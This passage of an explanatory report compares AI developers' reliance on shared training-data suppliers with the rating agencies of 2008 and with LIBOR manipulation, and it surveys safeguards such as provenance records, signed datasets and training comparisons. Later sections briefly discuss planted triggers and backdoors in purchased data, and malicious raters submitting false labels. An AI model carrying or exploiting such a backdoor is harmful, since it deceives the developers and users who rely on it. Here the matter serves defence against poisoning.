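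There is good support for this reply. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, and Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, both said publicly in 2007 that the trouble in risky mortgages would be contained. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept many of the supposedly safest tranches of the CDOs they created, and had some of the largest losses. They probably would not have kept them if they had known the ratings were wrong. If house prices had fallen without any rating agencies, many borrowers would still have defaulted.

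Investors consult a rating agency to get a judgement that doesn't depend on everyone else's. An agency that shares their assumption about house prices gives them no protection if the assumption is wrong. The ratings also added to the number of bad loans, because CDOs with triple-A tranches became the main buyers of the middle tranches of mortgage securities, and their demand helped lenders keep lending. Citigroup's chief executive told investigators that a $40 billion holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

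The agencies could also have tried harder. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, later said that the company was "not allocating nearly enough resources to get the ratings right", although at the time he had not thought its CDO ratings were wrong. Raymond McDaniel, then head of Moody's, told senators in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* that the company was not satisfied with how its ratings had performed.

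On balance, the mistake about house prices was widely shared, and the ratings made its consequences larger and more sudden. The claim that there would have been no crisis without the agencies is harder to support, because it can't be tested and banks might have found another way to convince themselves that the securities were safe.

### A coding error at Moody's

At least one set of bad ratings had nothing to do with house prices. Moody's gave triple-A ratings to some constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), which banks began selling in 2006. These notes earned money by insuring company bonds against default, and after a loss they took on more of this insurance to recover the money.

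In early 2007 a Moody's analyst found an error in the computer code behind those ratings. The error had raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, where a notch is one step on the rating scale. A committee in Europe then voted not to downgrade the notes, partly because it was worried about the company's reputation. The public learned of the error only in May 2008, when the *Financial Times* reported it.

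S&P had its own model and also gave CPDOs triple-A ratings, so an investor who compared the two agencies would have seen no sign of a problem. The bug in Moody's model was a simple coding error, like the test code that Equifax put into its live scoring system. Both companies knew about their errors before their customers did, but Moody's committee decided to leave the ratings alone, which was much worse than Equifax's slow repair.

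### What the reforms changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. The SEC (2023) adopted the sixth and last of its own rule changes thirteen years later. The act also introduced yearly examinations of the rating agencies and required firms that check the loans behind a security to give their findings to any agency rating it.

Issuers continued to pay for ratings after the 2008 crisis. Congress considered having an independent body choose the agency for each security, and the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a December 2012 report on the idea, but no such system followed. The *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, still describes the three big agencies as "issuer-pay".

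The European Union tried to help smaller agencies. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, an issuer that plans to use two or more agencies should consider one with less than 10% of the market, and has to document its decision if it doesn't appoint one. An issuer can therefore comply without appointing a smaller agency.

The market shares of S&P, Moody's and Fitch have barely moved:

| Market | Earlier combined share | Latest combined share |
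|---|---|---|
| United States, by number of ratings | 96% (2012 report) | 92.9% (end of 2025) |
| United Kingdom | 92.1% (2021) | 91.6% (2024) |
| European Union | Over 90% (2021 report) | 91.9% (2025) |

The earlier American figure comes from Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012), which cites the SEC. The earlier European figure comes from *The market for small credit rating agencies in the EU* (2021) by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. A fall of about three percentage points in 13 years is small for a reform of this size. This may be partly because the law could remove ratings from official rules but not from private ones. According to an opinion piece in Open Banker, mutual funds, pension plans and insurers still routinely require a rating from S&P or Moody's.

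The change has been larger in mortgage securities, the market where the agencies failed, than in the totals. Kroll, a newer agency, rated more of these securities than any other agency in 2025 (Bancroft, 2026, *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS*). Fitch was in the lead by the second quarter of 2026 (Bancroft, 2026, *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q*). So new agencies can win business when investors will accept their ratings.

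More competition may not make ratings better. As long as the issuer chooses and pays the agency, a new agency can attract customers by giving generous ratings. The *ESMA public response annex* (2026) lists *Financial Times* articles about newer agencies that rate private loans, including one from October 2025 on a warning by the Bank for International Settlements that such ratings may be inflated. The agencies dispute these doubts, and one study that had raised them was withdrawn.

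### How far data suppliers resemble rating agencies

Credit rating is more concentrated than data supply. The EU market shares for 2025 (S&P 50.4%, Moody's 29.6% and Fitch 11.8%) give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 0.36, equivalent to a market of fewer than three equal-sized firms. The available industry count gives an index of at least 0.14 for data suppliers. Data suppliers' positions are also less secure. Scale AI lost much of its business with leading developers within months of Meta's investment, while the three rating agencies kept more than 90% of their market after the worst failure in their history.

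The rating agencies' conflict of interest applies only partly to AI data suppliers. A bank that paid for a rating wanted a high grade, and the investors who needed an accurate one weren't paying. An AI developer wants the training data it buys to be good because it will use that data itself. The parallel is closest when a developer pays a supplier to build a test and then advertises its model's score, which puts the developer's customers in much the same position as those investors.

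Weak checking is probably the strongest parallel. CDO managers trusted the agencies, the agencies trusted the issuers' figures, and a second agency usually agreed with the first. A developer makes a similar mistake if its reviewers work from the supplier's own instructions, or if it tests its model on a thousand ordinary questions and concludes that rare cases are fine, just as the agencies relied on 20 years without a slump. Developers have an advantage, though, because they can write a test for a suspected defect in an afternoon, while the agencies couldn't make house prices fall to test their ratings.

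No law requires a developer to buy from Mercor or Surge, or treats a model more leniently for using their data. Developers can stop using a supplier they distrust, whereas investors often had to act on a triple-A rating they distrusted because their capital requirements or their permission to hold the security depended on it. Developers would have somewhat less freedom if regulators began to require a particular supplier's test.

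A rating, like LIBOR, is also a single published value that everyone uses in the same form. When S&P changed thousands of ratings in one day, every holder had the new ratings that day. Purchased data reaches users only after each developer has reworked it, so its effects vary from model to model, and there is usually no public announcement when the data is defective. The nearest equivalent to a mass downgrade would be a large supplier publicly warning of a serious defect, after which many companies might withdraw their models on the same day. That could be very disruptive for customers without a substitute, even if few of the models had learned the mistake.

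Finally, most users of AI models have not borrowed heavily on the assumption that the models are right. A shop whose model wrongly refuses refunds loses some money and customers, but this doesn't force other shops to sell anything or make their models less accurate. In 2008 each forced sale weakened other holders, so the damage grew well beyond the original mortgage losses. Something similar could happen if banks and funds used models trained on the same faulty data to decide what to buy and how much to borrow.

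## LIBOR and the failure of a shared reference rate

LIBOR, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, was the world's most widely used reference rate, a published interest rate that contracts use to set payments. It was based on submissions from a panel of large banks, whereas credit ratings came mainly from three companies, and its formula ignored the most extreme submissions. Banks spent years trying to push the rate up or down, even though this design should have made it much harder to distort, and replacing it took more than a decade.

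### Who used LIBOR

If a company borrows at LIBOR plus 2 percentage points and LIBOR rises from 3% to 4%, its interest rate rises from 5% to 6% without any negotiation. Banks created LIBOR in the 1980s for large loans that several banks made together, and it later spread to bonds, mortgages and student loans. Each new user made it more attractive to others. Some mortgage lenders, for example, switched from local rates to LIBOR because more people recognised it and it was easier to hedge.

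HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion used the rate. More than half of that was interest rate swaps, in which one side typically pays a fixed rate and the other pays LIBOR on a sum that never changes hands, so the $300 trillion was not money that anyone could lose. On a $100 million swap, a change of 0.01 percentage points in LIBOR moves $10,000 a year from one side to the other.

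### How sixteen quotes became one rate

The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, published LIBOR for ten currencies and fifteen lengths of loan, or 150 rates every working day. For each rate, the banks on a panel estimated what they would have to pay to borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. Their estimates didn't have to match any actual loans.

Until February 2011 the dollar panel had 16 banks. The calculation dropped the four highest quotes and the four lowest and averaged the remaining eight, according to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) to Barclays. (The Financial Services Authority was Britain's financial regulator at the time.)

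Suppose the 16 banks quote 5.00%, 5.02%, 5.04% and so on up to 5.30%. The middle eight quotes run from 5.08% to 5.22%, and their average is 5.15%. If the bank at 5.20% quotes 5.12% instead, its quote is 8 basis points lower but still among the middle eight, so the average of the eight falls by 1 basis point, to 5.14%.

A wilder quote gains the bank little. If it quotes 4%, the calculation drops that quote and counts the one at 5.06% instead, so the rate falls by only 1.75 basis points. The protection gets weaker as more banks join in:

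| Banks that quote 4% | Largest possible fall in the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 basis points |
| 2 | 4 basis points |
| 4 | 8 basis points |
| 5 | 22 basis points |

The calculation drops the four lowest quotes, so up to four false low quotes can't move the rate outside the range of the honest ones, but a fifth would be counted.

A quote of 4% would probably have failed the routine check for gross errors. But if all 16 banks quote 8 basis points too low, the rate is also 8 basis points too low, and no quote stands out. Wheatley considered replacing the average with the median or with a randomly chosen quote from the middle of the range. Neither would help when every quote has the same error.

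### Traders who asked for a better rate

Many banks on the panels also traded contracts whose value depended on LIBOR. In March 2006 a Barclays trader told the employee who submitted the bank's dollar quotes that the desk had about $80 billion of contracts due to reset the following Monday. One basis point on that sum over three months is worth about $2 million. The submitter replied that he would quote 4.90%, although he "should be posting" 4.91%. If his quote was included in the average, that one-basis-point difference moved the rate by an eighth of a basis point, worth about $250,000 to the desk.

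The Financial Services Authority found at least 173 such requests for dollar LIBOR at Barclays between January 2005 and May 2009. It compared 111 requests with the quotes that followed, and about 70% of the quotes were consistent with what the trader wanted. Some would have matched by chance, but submitters also agreed to requests in writing, and one admitted moving quotes by a basis point or two.

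Traders knew that one bank had little influence on the rate. A Barclays trader spent months persuading traders at other banks to push down EURIBOR, a similar rate for euros, on one day in March 2007. He told one of them afterwards that "the trick is you must not do this alone".

UBS went further, making at least 1,900 documented requests about yen LIBOR, according to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) to the bank. More than 1,000 of these went to brokers, who arrange deals between banks. Some brokers sent out daily estimates of where LIBOR would settle. Several panel banks relied on these estimates, and some occasionally copied them. On June 28, 2007, one broker had settled on 0.86% for the six-month yen rate, then raised it to suit a UBS trader. A bank that copied the estimate would have passed on the trader's figure, perhaps without knowing it. Some of the panel's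 apparently independent quotes therefore had a common source that one trader could influence.

UBS also took advantage of the cut-off between counted and uncounted quotes. By mid-December 2007, its three-month yen quote had been in the lowest quarter for weeks, so it didn't count. On December 17, when a higher rate would help its traders, UBS raised the quote by two basis points, enough to make it count. The next day it cut the quote by ten basis points.

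### Low quotes during the financial crisis

The traders asked for higher or lower rates depending on what each held that day. From 2007, banks had another reason to misreport, which pushed them all in the same direction.

Each bank's quote was public. When lending between banks dried up in the second half of 2007, journalists began treating a high quote as a sign that a bank was in trouble. Barclays had some of the highest quotes, and in September 2007 a journalist asked in a Bloomberg article what was wrong with the bank. Managers then told submitters to keep their quotes closer to those of other banks. On November 29 a submitter wanted to quote 5.50% for one-month dollar loans, although the offers he could see in the market were at 5.60%. After a conference call Barclays quoted 5.30%, the same rate as another bank's quote.

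Barclays staff believed that the other banks were also quoting too low. If they were right, Barclays' own understatement made little difference on many days, because its three-month dollar quote was usually still among the four highest, which the calculation excluded.

When most banks misstate their borrowing costs in the same direction, trimming can make the rate less accurate. Suppose borrowing costs every bank 5.00%, but 12 of the 16 quote 4.80% to look healthy. The four honest quotes are the highest, so the calculation drops them and the rate is 4.80%. A plain average of all 16 quotes would have been 4.85%.

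This could happen without the banks conspiring. UBS told its submitters in August 2007 to "err on the low side", and later to keep their quotes near the middle of the other banks' quotes. In June 2008 it started moving its quotes towards its actual borrowing rates, but stopped after about two weeks because it seemed to be the only bank making that change and was afraid of attracting attention.

Actual loans could have exposed the low quotes, but there were very few to check against. When a Barclays manager asked the regulator in March 2008, "what is the right LIBOR?", there was no good answer. The shortage of loans also means that nobody can say exactly how far the published rate was from the true one. On April 16, 2008, *The Wall Street Journal* reported doubts about banks' quotes, and the next day UBS and several other banks raised theirs, which suggests that their earlier quotes had been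 too low.

Barclays staff had raised the problem with the Financial Services Authority by telephone that spring. The regulator's internal auditors later concluded that it should have considered the likelihood that banks were quoting low.

### Fines and quashed convictions

In June 2012 the Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million. The same day, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) imposed a $200 million penalty on the bank for false reports made both to help traders and to protect its reputation (CFTC, 2012). In December UBS agreed to pay about 1.4 billion Swiss francs to authorities in several countries (UBS, 2012). These penalties punished misconduct and did not measure the harm. Much of the harm was a transfer, since a borrower whose payments depended on LIBOR gained from a rate that was too low and the lender lost the same amount.

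British prosecutors also brought criminal charges. Their investigation led to nine convictions, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025). Tom Hayes, who had traded yen contracts at UBS and Citigroup, received 14 years in prison, which an appeal court reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, received four years for conspiring to manipulate EURIBOR.

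On July 23, 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Hayes and Palombo. According to the summary of *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), a quote was an opinion, and a bank could often choose from a range of legitimate rates. A quote was false only if it didn't reflect the submitter's actual opinion. Hayes admitted asking for quotes that suited his trades but said he wanted them only from within that range. The trial judge told the jury that any quote influenced by trading advantage was, as a matter of law, not genuine, which kept the jury from considering Hayes's defence. Palombo's trial involved the same basic error.

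The court found "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, and did not find him innocent. It also did not hold that banks were free to quote whatever rates suited them, and the regulators' fines were not part of the case. *UK Supreme Court Decision in R v Hayes/Palombo* (Dalling and Kell, 2025) reports that the Serious Fraud Office considers several other convictions potentially unsafe.

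### Twelve years to replace a number

In September 2012 Wheatley recommended repairing LIBOR instead of replacing it. He thought a quick replacement would risk financial instability and many lawsuits over existing contracts. The scandal hadn't noticeably reduced LIBOR's use, and there was no obvious substitute. He proposed that regulators supervise the quotes, that banks check them against real transactions, and that the number of published rates fall from 150 to as few as 20.

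The contracts themselves were a large part of the problem. Most had a fallback clause, which set out what to do if the rate wasn't available, but these clauses were written for a missed day rather than the permanent loss of the rate. According to HM Treasury, the usual clause was to ask a group of banks for quotes and average them. Those were often the same banks that set LIBOR, so they might refuse to quote in the circumstances that had made LIBOR fail. Even if they agreed, they could hardly have answered separate requests for so many contracts.

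The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of market regulators, published 19 principles for reference rates in July 2013. The principles make the organisation that publishes a rate responsible for every stage of producing it (IOSCO 2013). The rate should be based on real transactions in an active market, although each day's figure need not come from transactions alone. Firms that submit estimates should follow a code of conduct. The publisher should keep records for five years, have its work audited, and plan for what happens if the rate ends. The principles were not law, and most of IOSCO's members did not regulate the publishers or the banks that submitted quotes.

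The EU also began with non-binding rules, ESMA and EBA's *Principles for Benchmark-Setting Processes in the EU* (2013). ("Benchmark" is the financial industry's word for a reference rate.) The EU's Benchmarks Regulation, which has applied since 2018, made many such rules compulsory. Publishers of reference rates in the EU need authorisation or registration, and supervised firms that use a rate need a written plan in case it changes or ends. Britain kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

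Better rules couldn't bring back the lending that LIBOR was supposed to measure. In 2017 British regulators warned that there were too few loans between banks for LIBOR to last. The banks agreed to keep quoting rates until the end of 2021, or June 2023 for dollar LIBOR, while users moved to other rates.

For dollars, the main replacement was the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which is calculated from actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds. Traders can't move it just by changing an estimate, though Wheatley pointed out that in a thin market, a few trades at odd prices can move a transaction-based average. SOFR reflects almost none of the risk that a bank will fail, so it is usually lower than LIBOR, and old contracts needed an extra margin to make up the difference.

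Many derivatives moved off LIBOR in bulk. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, converted the contracts they handled, and most other derivatives switched under fallback terms that their users had adopted through a shared protocol, according to FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel*. Some loans and bonds were harder to change because both sides had to agree. For these, the Financial Conduct Authority, the successor to the Financial Services Authority, required a "synthetic" LIBOR to be published temporarily, calculated with a formula instead of banks' quotes.

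The last three synthetic LIBOR rates were published for the final time on September 30, 2024, twelve years after Wheatley's report. The Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) describes an effort of "well over a decade" by regulators and firms in many countries. As late as 2020, the Bank estimated that around $400 trillion of contracts used LIBOR.

### What carries over to data suppliers

Some purchased data depends on judgement, much as LIBOR quotes did. A buyer can check a tax threshold against the law, but no outside record shows that a nurse should have scored an answer 4 instead of 3. The Supreme Court's reasoning illustrates how hard such data is to challenge. If several scores are defensible, a rater can always choose the highest without making a provable error.

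A supplier can also push its workers towards the majority answer by taking assignments away from those who disagree with it. Workers then have a reason to guess what the others will choose, so high agreement between them would be poor evidence of quality, just as the closeness of banks' quotes in 2008 was poor evidence that the quotes were right.

The conflict of interest is usually weaker with licensed data than it was with LIBOR. A bank's traders could earn millions from a small change in LIBOR, while a person who rates answers for a data supplier normally gains nothing from how the model behaves. A doctor who advises a drug company and rates answers about its product could be an exception.

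A developer's backup supplier may have the same flaw as LIBOR's fallbacks, because it may rely on the same experts or AI model as the main supplier.

LIBOR differs from purchased data most in how errors spread. When LIBOR was one basis point too high, every payment that used that day's rate was off by one basis point. Faulty purchased data affects each model differently because each developer reworks what it buys.

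Data suppliers are also easier to replace than LIBOR was, because a developer can leave one without its own customers' consent, as Scale AI's largest customers did. Removing a defect that models have already learned takes longer than switching suppliers. The developer has to trace the faulty records, including any rewritten copies, then retrain or correct the model and test it again. Other companies may have built products on the old version, or fine-tuned copies of it that the developer can't change. Each company would have to make its own repair, much as each borrower and lender had to change their own loan.

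## What model developers can do

The simplest way for a developer to depend less on one data supplier is to buy from a second. This helps only if the two suppliers make different mistakes, but people working separately often make the same ones.

### Using several suppliers

The best evidence comes from N-version programming, a software engineering method in which several people write the same program without consulting each other, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million random cases.

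Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if they had failed independently. Roughly half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot the same one of the two possible arrangements. Using two universities didn't help, because every shared fault appeared in programs from both.

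Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that N-version programming was useless, and later work on their data supports them. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculates that, on average, a majority vote of three programs failed 19 times less often than a single program. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about 640 times less often. In another experiment, with 20 programs, the gain ranged from about twofold to 64-fold, and it was smallest where single programs were most reliable. A developer that already buys good data may therefore gain less from a second supplier than one that buys bad data.

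Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI agents:

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if independent | About 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 698 | 387 |
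| Average failures of a majority vote of three | 37 | 131 |

Voting helped the AI programs much less. Many of them had the same fault: they calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. A vote among three programs got rid of the faults that only one program had, including those of the worst program, which failed 10,469 times. But just under a third of the possible groups of three still failed, on about 416 cases each, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

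Data suppliers can share mistakes in the same way. Two of them may hire the same accountant, copy their instructions from the same guide, or use the same AI model to draft answers. Workers may also use AI without permission, and if workers at two suppliers ask the same chatbot, they may well submit the same wrong answer. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that several contractors who helped train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI, and that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors now audit for unauthorized use.

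Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers work out how parts could fail together and change the design, rather than leaving diversity to chance. A developer could similarly require its second supplier to use different experts, a different guide and a different AI model from the first. It is hard to say how much this would help. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed such practices for software in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (2000) and found too little evidence for any strong general recommendation.

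A developer can check a supplier's work without buying all its data twice. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that writing N versions of a program costs around N times as much as writing one. But suppose a second supplier redoes only 500 of the 10,000 refund decisions, without seeing the first supplier's answers. This adds about 5% to the cost, plus setup costs. About 25 of the 500 will be late deliveries, and if the second supplier works from the shop's actual policy, it will disagree with the first on nearly all of them. When disagreements cluster on one kind of case, a misreading is a more likely cause than carelessness.

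### Changing the model but not the data

A company that uses AI might add a second brand of model to protect itself against shared failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. So mixing brands helps somewhat, although Gorbett and colleagues found that it barely changed how often two models accepted the same false claim. A company that switches brands also usually can't tell whether the new model was trained on data from the same supplier.

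Retraining on the same data protects even less. It corrects mistakes that depended on the random seed, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* explains that it does little about mistakes caused by an unrepresentative dataset. It also does little about a wrong answer that is repeated in all the records.

### Provenance records and signed datasets

A provenance record lists who wrote each item, which guide and AI model they used, who reviewed it and what the reviewer changed. If someone finds last year's tax threshold in one answer, they can use the record to find every other answer based on the same guide. The supplier has to keep this record during the work, because it is very hard to reconstruct later. The developer then has to extend the record to any copies it rewrites.

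A digital signature shows whether the data has changed since the supplier signed it. The supplier's software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file does, and signs the hash with a secret key. The developer recalculates the hash on delivery and again just before training. If either result differs from the signed hash, the file has changed.

Signing is cheap and reliably detects tampering in transit or in storage. It doesn't detect honest errors, and it doesn't help if an intruder steals the key or alters the records before the supplier signs them. Signing each worker's submission as it arrives would leave an intruder less time to alter it.

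### Training with and without one supplier's data

To isolate a supplier's effect, a developer can train a model twice, once with that supplier's data and once with the same amount of data from elsewhere. Huxiu reports that some developers already run such comparisons. Comparing the two models' individual answers is much more sensitive than comparing their test scores, which a rare defect hardly changes.

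Suppose a developer trains three copies of a model with the refund data and three without it, and gives all six the same 10,000 requests, 50 of which are late deliveries. The three copies trained on the data refuse those 50 and the other three approve them. Suppose also that each copy approves or refuses 500 of the other requests at random, with equal probability. For each of these, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all three copies in one group approve it and all three in the other refuse it, so this will happen about 16 times. The staff can then read only the 66 or so requests on which the two groups split, which they can find without an answer key, and most of these will be late deliveries.

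This method can miss a defect that two suppliers share, because a model trained without one supplier's data can still learn the same mistake from the other's. To catch such defects, the developer would also have to remove suppliers in pairs. Four suppliers form six pairs, so training three copies for each pair would take 18 more runs. Small models are less expensive to train, but they may not learn the same mistakes as large ones. The comparison also can't reveal a planted trigger unless one of the requests happens to contain it.

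### Independent tests, hidden checks and repeated labels

A test is most useful when its writers have no tie to the supplier of the training data and work from the shop's policy or the tax law without ever seeing the supplier's guide. Such a test can catch shared misreadings and, if the writers have different backgrounds from the supplier's workers, some biases. It is expensive because it needs its own experts, and it covers only the situations they think of.

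Developers can also come to depend on the same outside tester. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at three rival developers involved one testing firm. Those incidents were about security, but a faulty answer key from a shared tester could mislead several developers in the same way.

Suppliers can find careless workers cheaply by hiding tasks with known answers among the ordinary ones. A buyer can use the same idea to estimate how many errors its own reviewers miss. Suppose it plants 50 wrong answers in a delivery, and the reviewers find 40 of them along with 200 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the reviewers have found 80% of the real errors and missed about 50. Real errors are probably harder to spot, so the reviewers have likely missed more than 50.

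Repeated labelling means giving the same item to two or more workers. Suppose two workers each mark 100 replies as safe or unsafe. Both mark 85 safe and 5 unsafe, and they disagree on the other 10, five in each direction. Their agreement of 90% sounds good. But each of them marked 90% of the replies safe, and two people who did that at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

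kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

This is much less impressive. Of the 15 replies that at least one worker marked unsafe, both marked only five.

A low kappa is a sign of unclear instructions or careless work, but a high one doesn't mean the answers are right, since workers who share a misreading or copy from the same chatbot will also agree.

### Security terms in contracts

OpenAI's published security terms, *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), require suppliers to report any actual or suspected incident within 48 hours, including unauthorised changes to data as well as theft. Suppliers must also keep OpenAI's data separate from other customers' data, log what each administrator does, name their critical sub-suppliers on request and have an independent audit every year. OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026) extends the company's minimum standards to subcontractors and their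 suppliers. The security terms do not address label accuracy, though OpenAI may set requirements for it in individual contracts, which are confidential.

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) are stricter. They apply to professional services subcontractors, and it isn't clear whether that includes data suppliers. They require notice within 24 hours, and they bar staff from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI approves. A similar staffing rule for data suppliers would reduce the number of workers that rival developers share. However, the terms also forbid subcontractors from telling third parties about an incident involving OpenAI's confidential data, unless OpenAI or the law requires it. In a data contract, such a clause could delay a warning to the supplier's other customers.

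Developers also have to check that suppliers do what they promise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access to the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. Its previous risk report did not cover the feedback platforms. Anthropic was concerned about people misusing its models, and its review found no clearly concerning case, but a malicious person with such a job might also be able to submit false ratings.

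### Tracing and removing a bad batch

To find out which models trained on a faulty batch, the developer needs a log of the batches used in every training run. The log should also cover rewritten copies of a batch and any data that an affected model later generated for training other models. The developer should keep its own copy of each delivery, since a supplier may delete its copy when the contract ends. Tampering is harder to trace because a planted trigger could go unnoticed for longer than security logs are kept. OpenAI's professional services terms require subcontractors to keep these logs for at least a year.

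The most reliable way to remove a batch is to go back to a copy of the model saved before training on it and repeat the later training without it. If the developer trained on four batches in turn and saved the model after each, it can remove the last batch by going back to the previous copy, but removing the first means repeating the training on the other three. Huxiu reports that developers can post-train for different fields separately and then combine the results in one model. A developer that works this way could remove a bad batch of tax questions by repeating only the tax training and the final combination.

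Training the finished model on corrected answers until it stops giving the wrong one is cheaper than retraining it from scratch. This is a form of machine unlearning, and it may be enough to fix a single wrong fact. But the developer can check only the questions it thinks of, and the old answer may come back when a user words a question unusually or a customer fine-tunes the model. A planted backdoor is harder to fix, because further training on clean data doesn't always remove it, and a developer that doesn't know the trigger can't easily test whether the backdoor is gone.

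### A check that two developers could run together

So far, these measures tell a developer only about its own models. To find out whether a supplier's data causes the same mistakes in rival models, North and South could compare results through a neutral laboratory without showing anyone their data:

1. The laboratory writes 2,000 questions in the supplier's field and checks the answers against primary sources.
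2. North and South each choose a different small open model. Each trains three copies with the supplier's data and three with the same amount of other data.
3. Each sends the laboratory only the copies' answers.
4. For each developer, the laboratory lists the questions that all three copies trained on the supplier's data get wrong in the same way and the other three get right.
5. It counts the questions that appear on both lists with the same wrong answer.

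If North's list has 40 questions and South's has 50, about 40 × 50 ÷ 2,000 = 1 question would be on both by chance. An overlap of 30 would suggest that the supplier's data is the cause. Some questions could also be on both lists because they are easy to get wrong after any change in training. To measure this, each developer could train three more copies on data from a supplier that the other doesn't use, and the laboratory could repeat the comparison.

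The check would take 18 small training runs. Because the models are small and public, their answers would reveal little about either company's next product, though North and South would have to admit to each other that they use the same supplier. The laboratory could then tell both developers and the supplier which questions were affected, and each could search its own records.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that takes less work and needs no answer key. It uses pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both certainly share an error. But a model that has learned last year's tax threshold will usually accept the false claim and reject the true one. The test would miss this mistake because the model doesn't contradict itself.

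### Who would pay

A developer that avoids its rivals' suppliers pays the whole cost, while other people get much of the benefit. Suppose separate data would cost one developer, North, an extra $2 million a year. It would bring North $1 million through better service to its own customers, and save $3 million for people who use other companies' models and rely on North's as a check or a backup. The total benefit is twice the cost, but North would lose $1 million. Its rival, South, is in the same position, so each would prefer the other to pay.

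Concern for their reputation could lead developers to use the same data suppliers as their rivals, because a developer whose model fails alone looks careless, while one whose model fails along with every rival's can blame the supplier. But a developer whose model keeps working when the others fail could win many of their customers, which is a reason to choose different suppliers.

Developers have good reason to pay for measures that improve their own models, such as hidden checks, independent tests and training comparisons. They have less reason to choose a different supplier for diversity, or to tell rivals about a defect. Customers who need models to fail separately have more reason to pay for supplier diversity. A hospital that uses South's model to check doses chosen by North's could ask both companies who supplied their medical data, though a single clinic probably wouldn't get an answer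 and a large hospital group might. The hospital could also pay more for two models without a supplier in common.

Suppliers can spread the cost of some checks across their customers. A $500,000 audit split among ten customers costs each of them $50,000. But a defect that the audit misses could affect all ten, so developers would still need their own checks. A cheaper improvement would be a contract that requires the supplier to warn the developer of any confirmed data error within 48 hours, whichever customer found it. This would cost the developer almost nothing and let it benefit from every other customer's checks. OpenAI already sets the same 48-hour deadline for security incidents.

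## What regulators and standard-setters can do

A developer knows its own suppliers but not which rivals use them. Shelby likewise says of banks and AI companies that many firms can come to depend on one provider without any of them seeing the full extent of that dependence. A regulator can combine many companies' records, so it can probably help most by finding out which developers share suppliers.

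### Finding out who shares a supplier

Public sources only partly show which AI developers share data suppliers. The map by Cen and colleagues leaves out private deals. The OECD's public register of AI incidents has an entry, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, that names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as customers of Mercor. But a register of incidents reveals a shared supplier only after something has gone wrong.

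Governments could require developers to publish their suppliers' names or to report them to a regulator in confidence. The EU already uses confidential reporting in finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, and the authorities combine the registers to find the suppliers that many firms rely on.

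To trace shared defects, both suppliers and developers would have to report, using the same identification number for each dataset. The supplier knows who bought each dataset and which guide and AI model its workers used. Only the developer knows which records it kept and which models it trained on them. Suppliers' names alone would reveal little about shared defects, because two developers can buy different data from the same supplier, or the same archive from different suppliers.

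Suppose a supplier reports that it sold dataset 4471, a set of tax questions, to three developers: North, South and East. North and East report training models on it, while South reports that it rejected the data. The regulator then knows that only North and East trained models on the dataset, and can warn them if someone finds a mistake in it.

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
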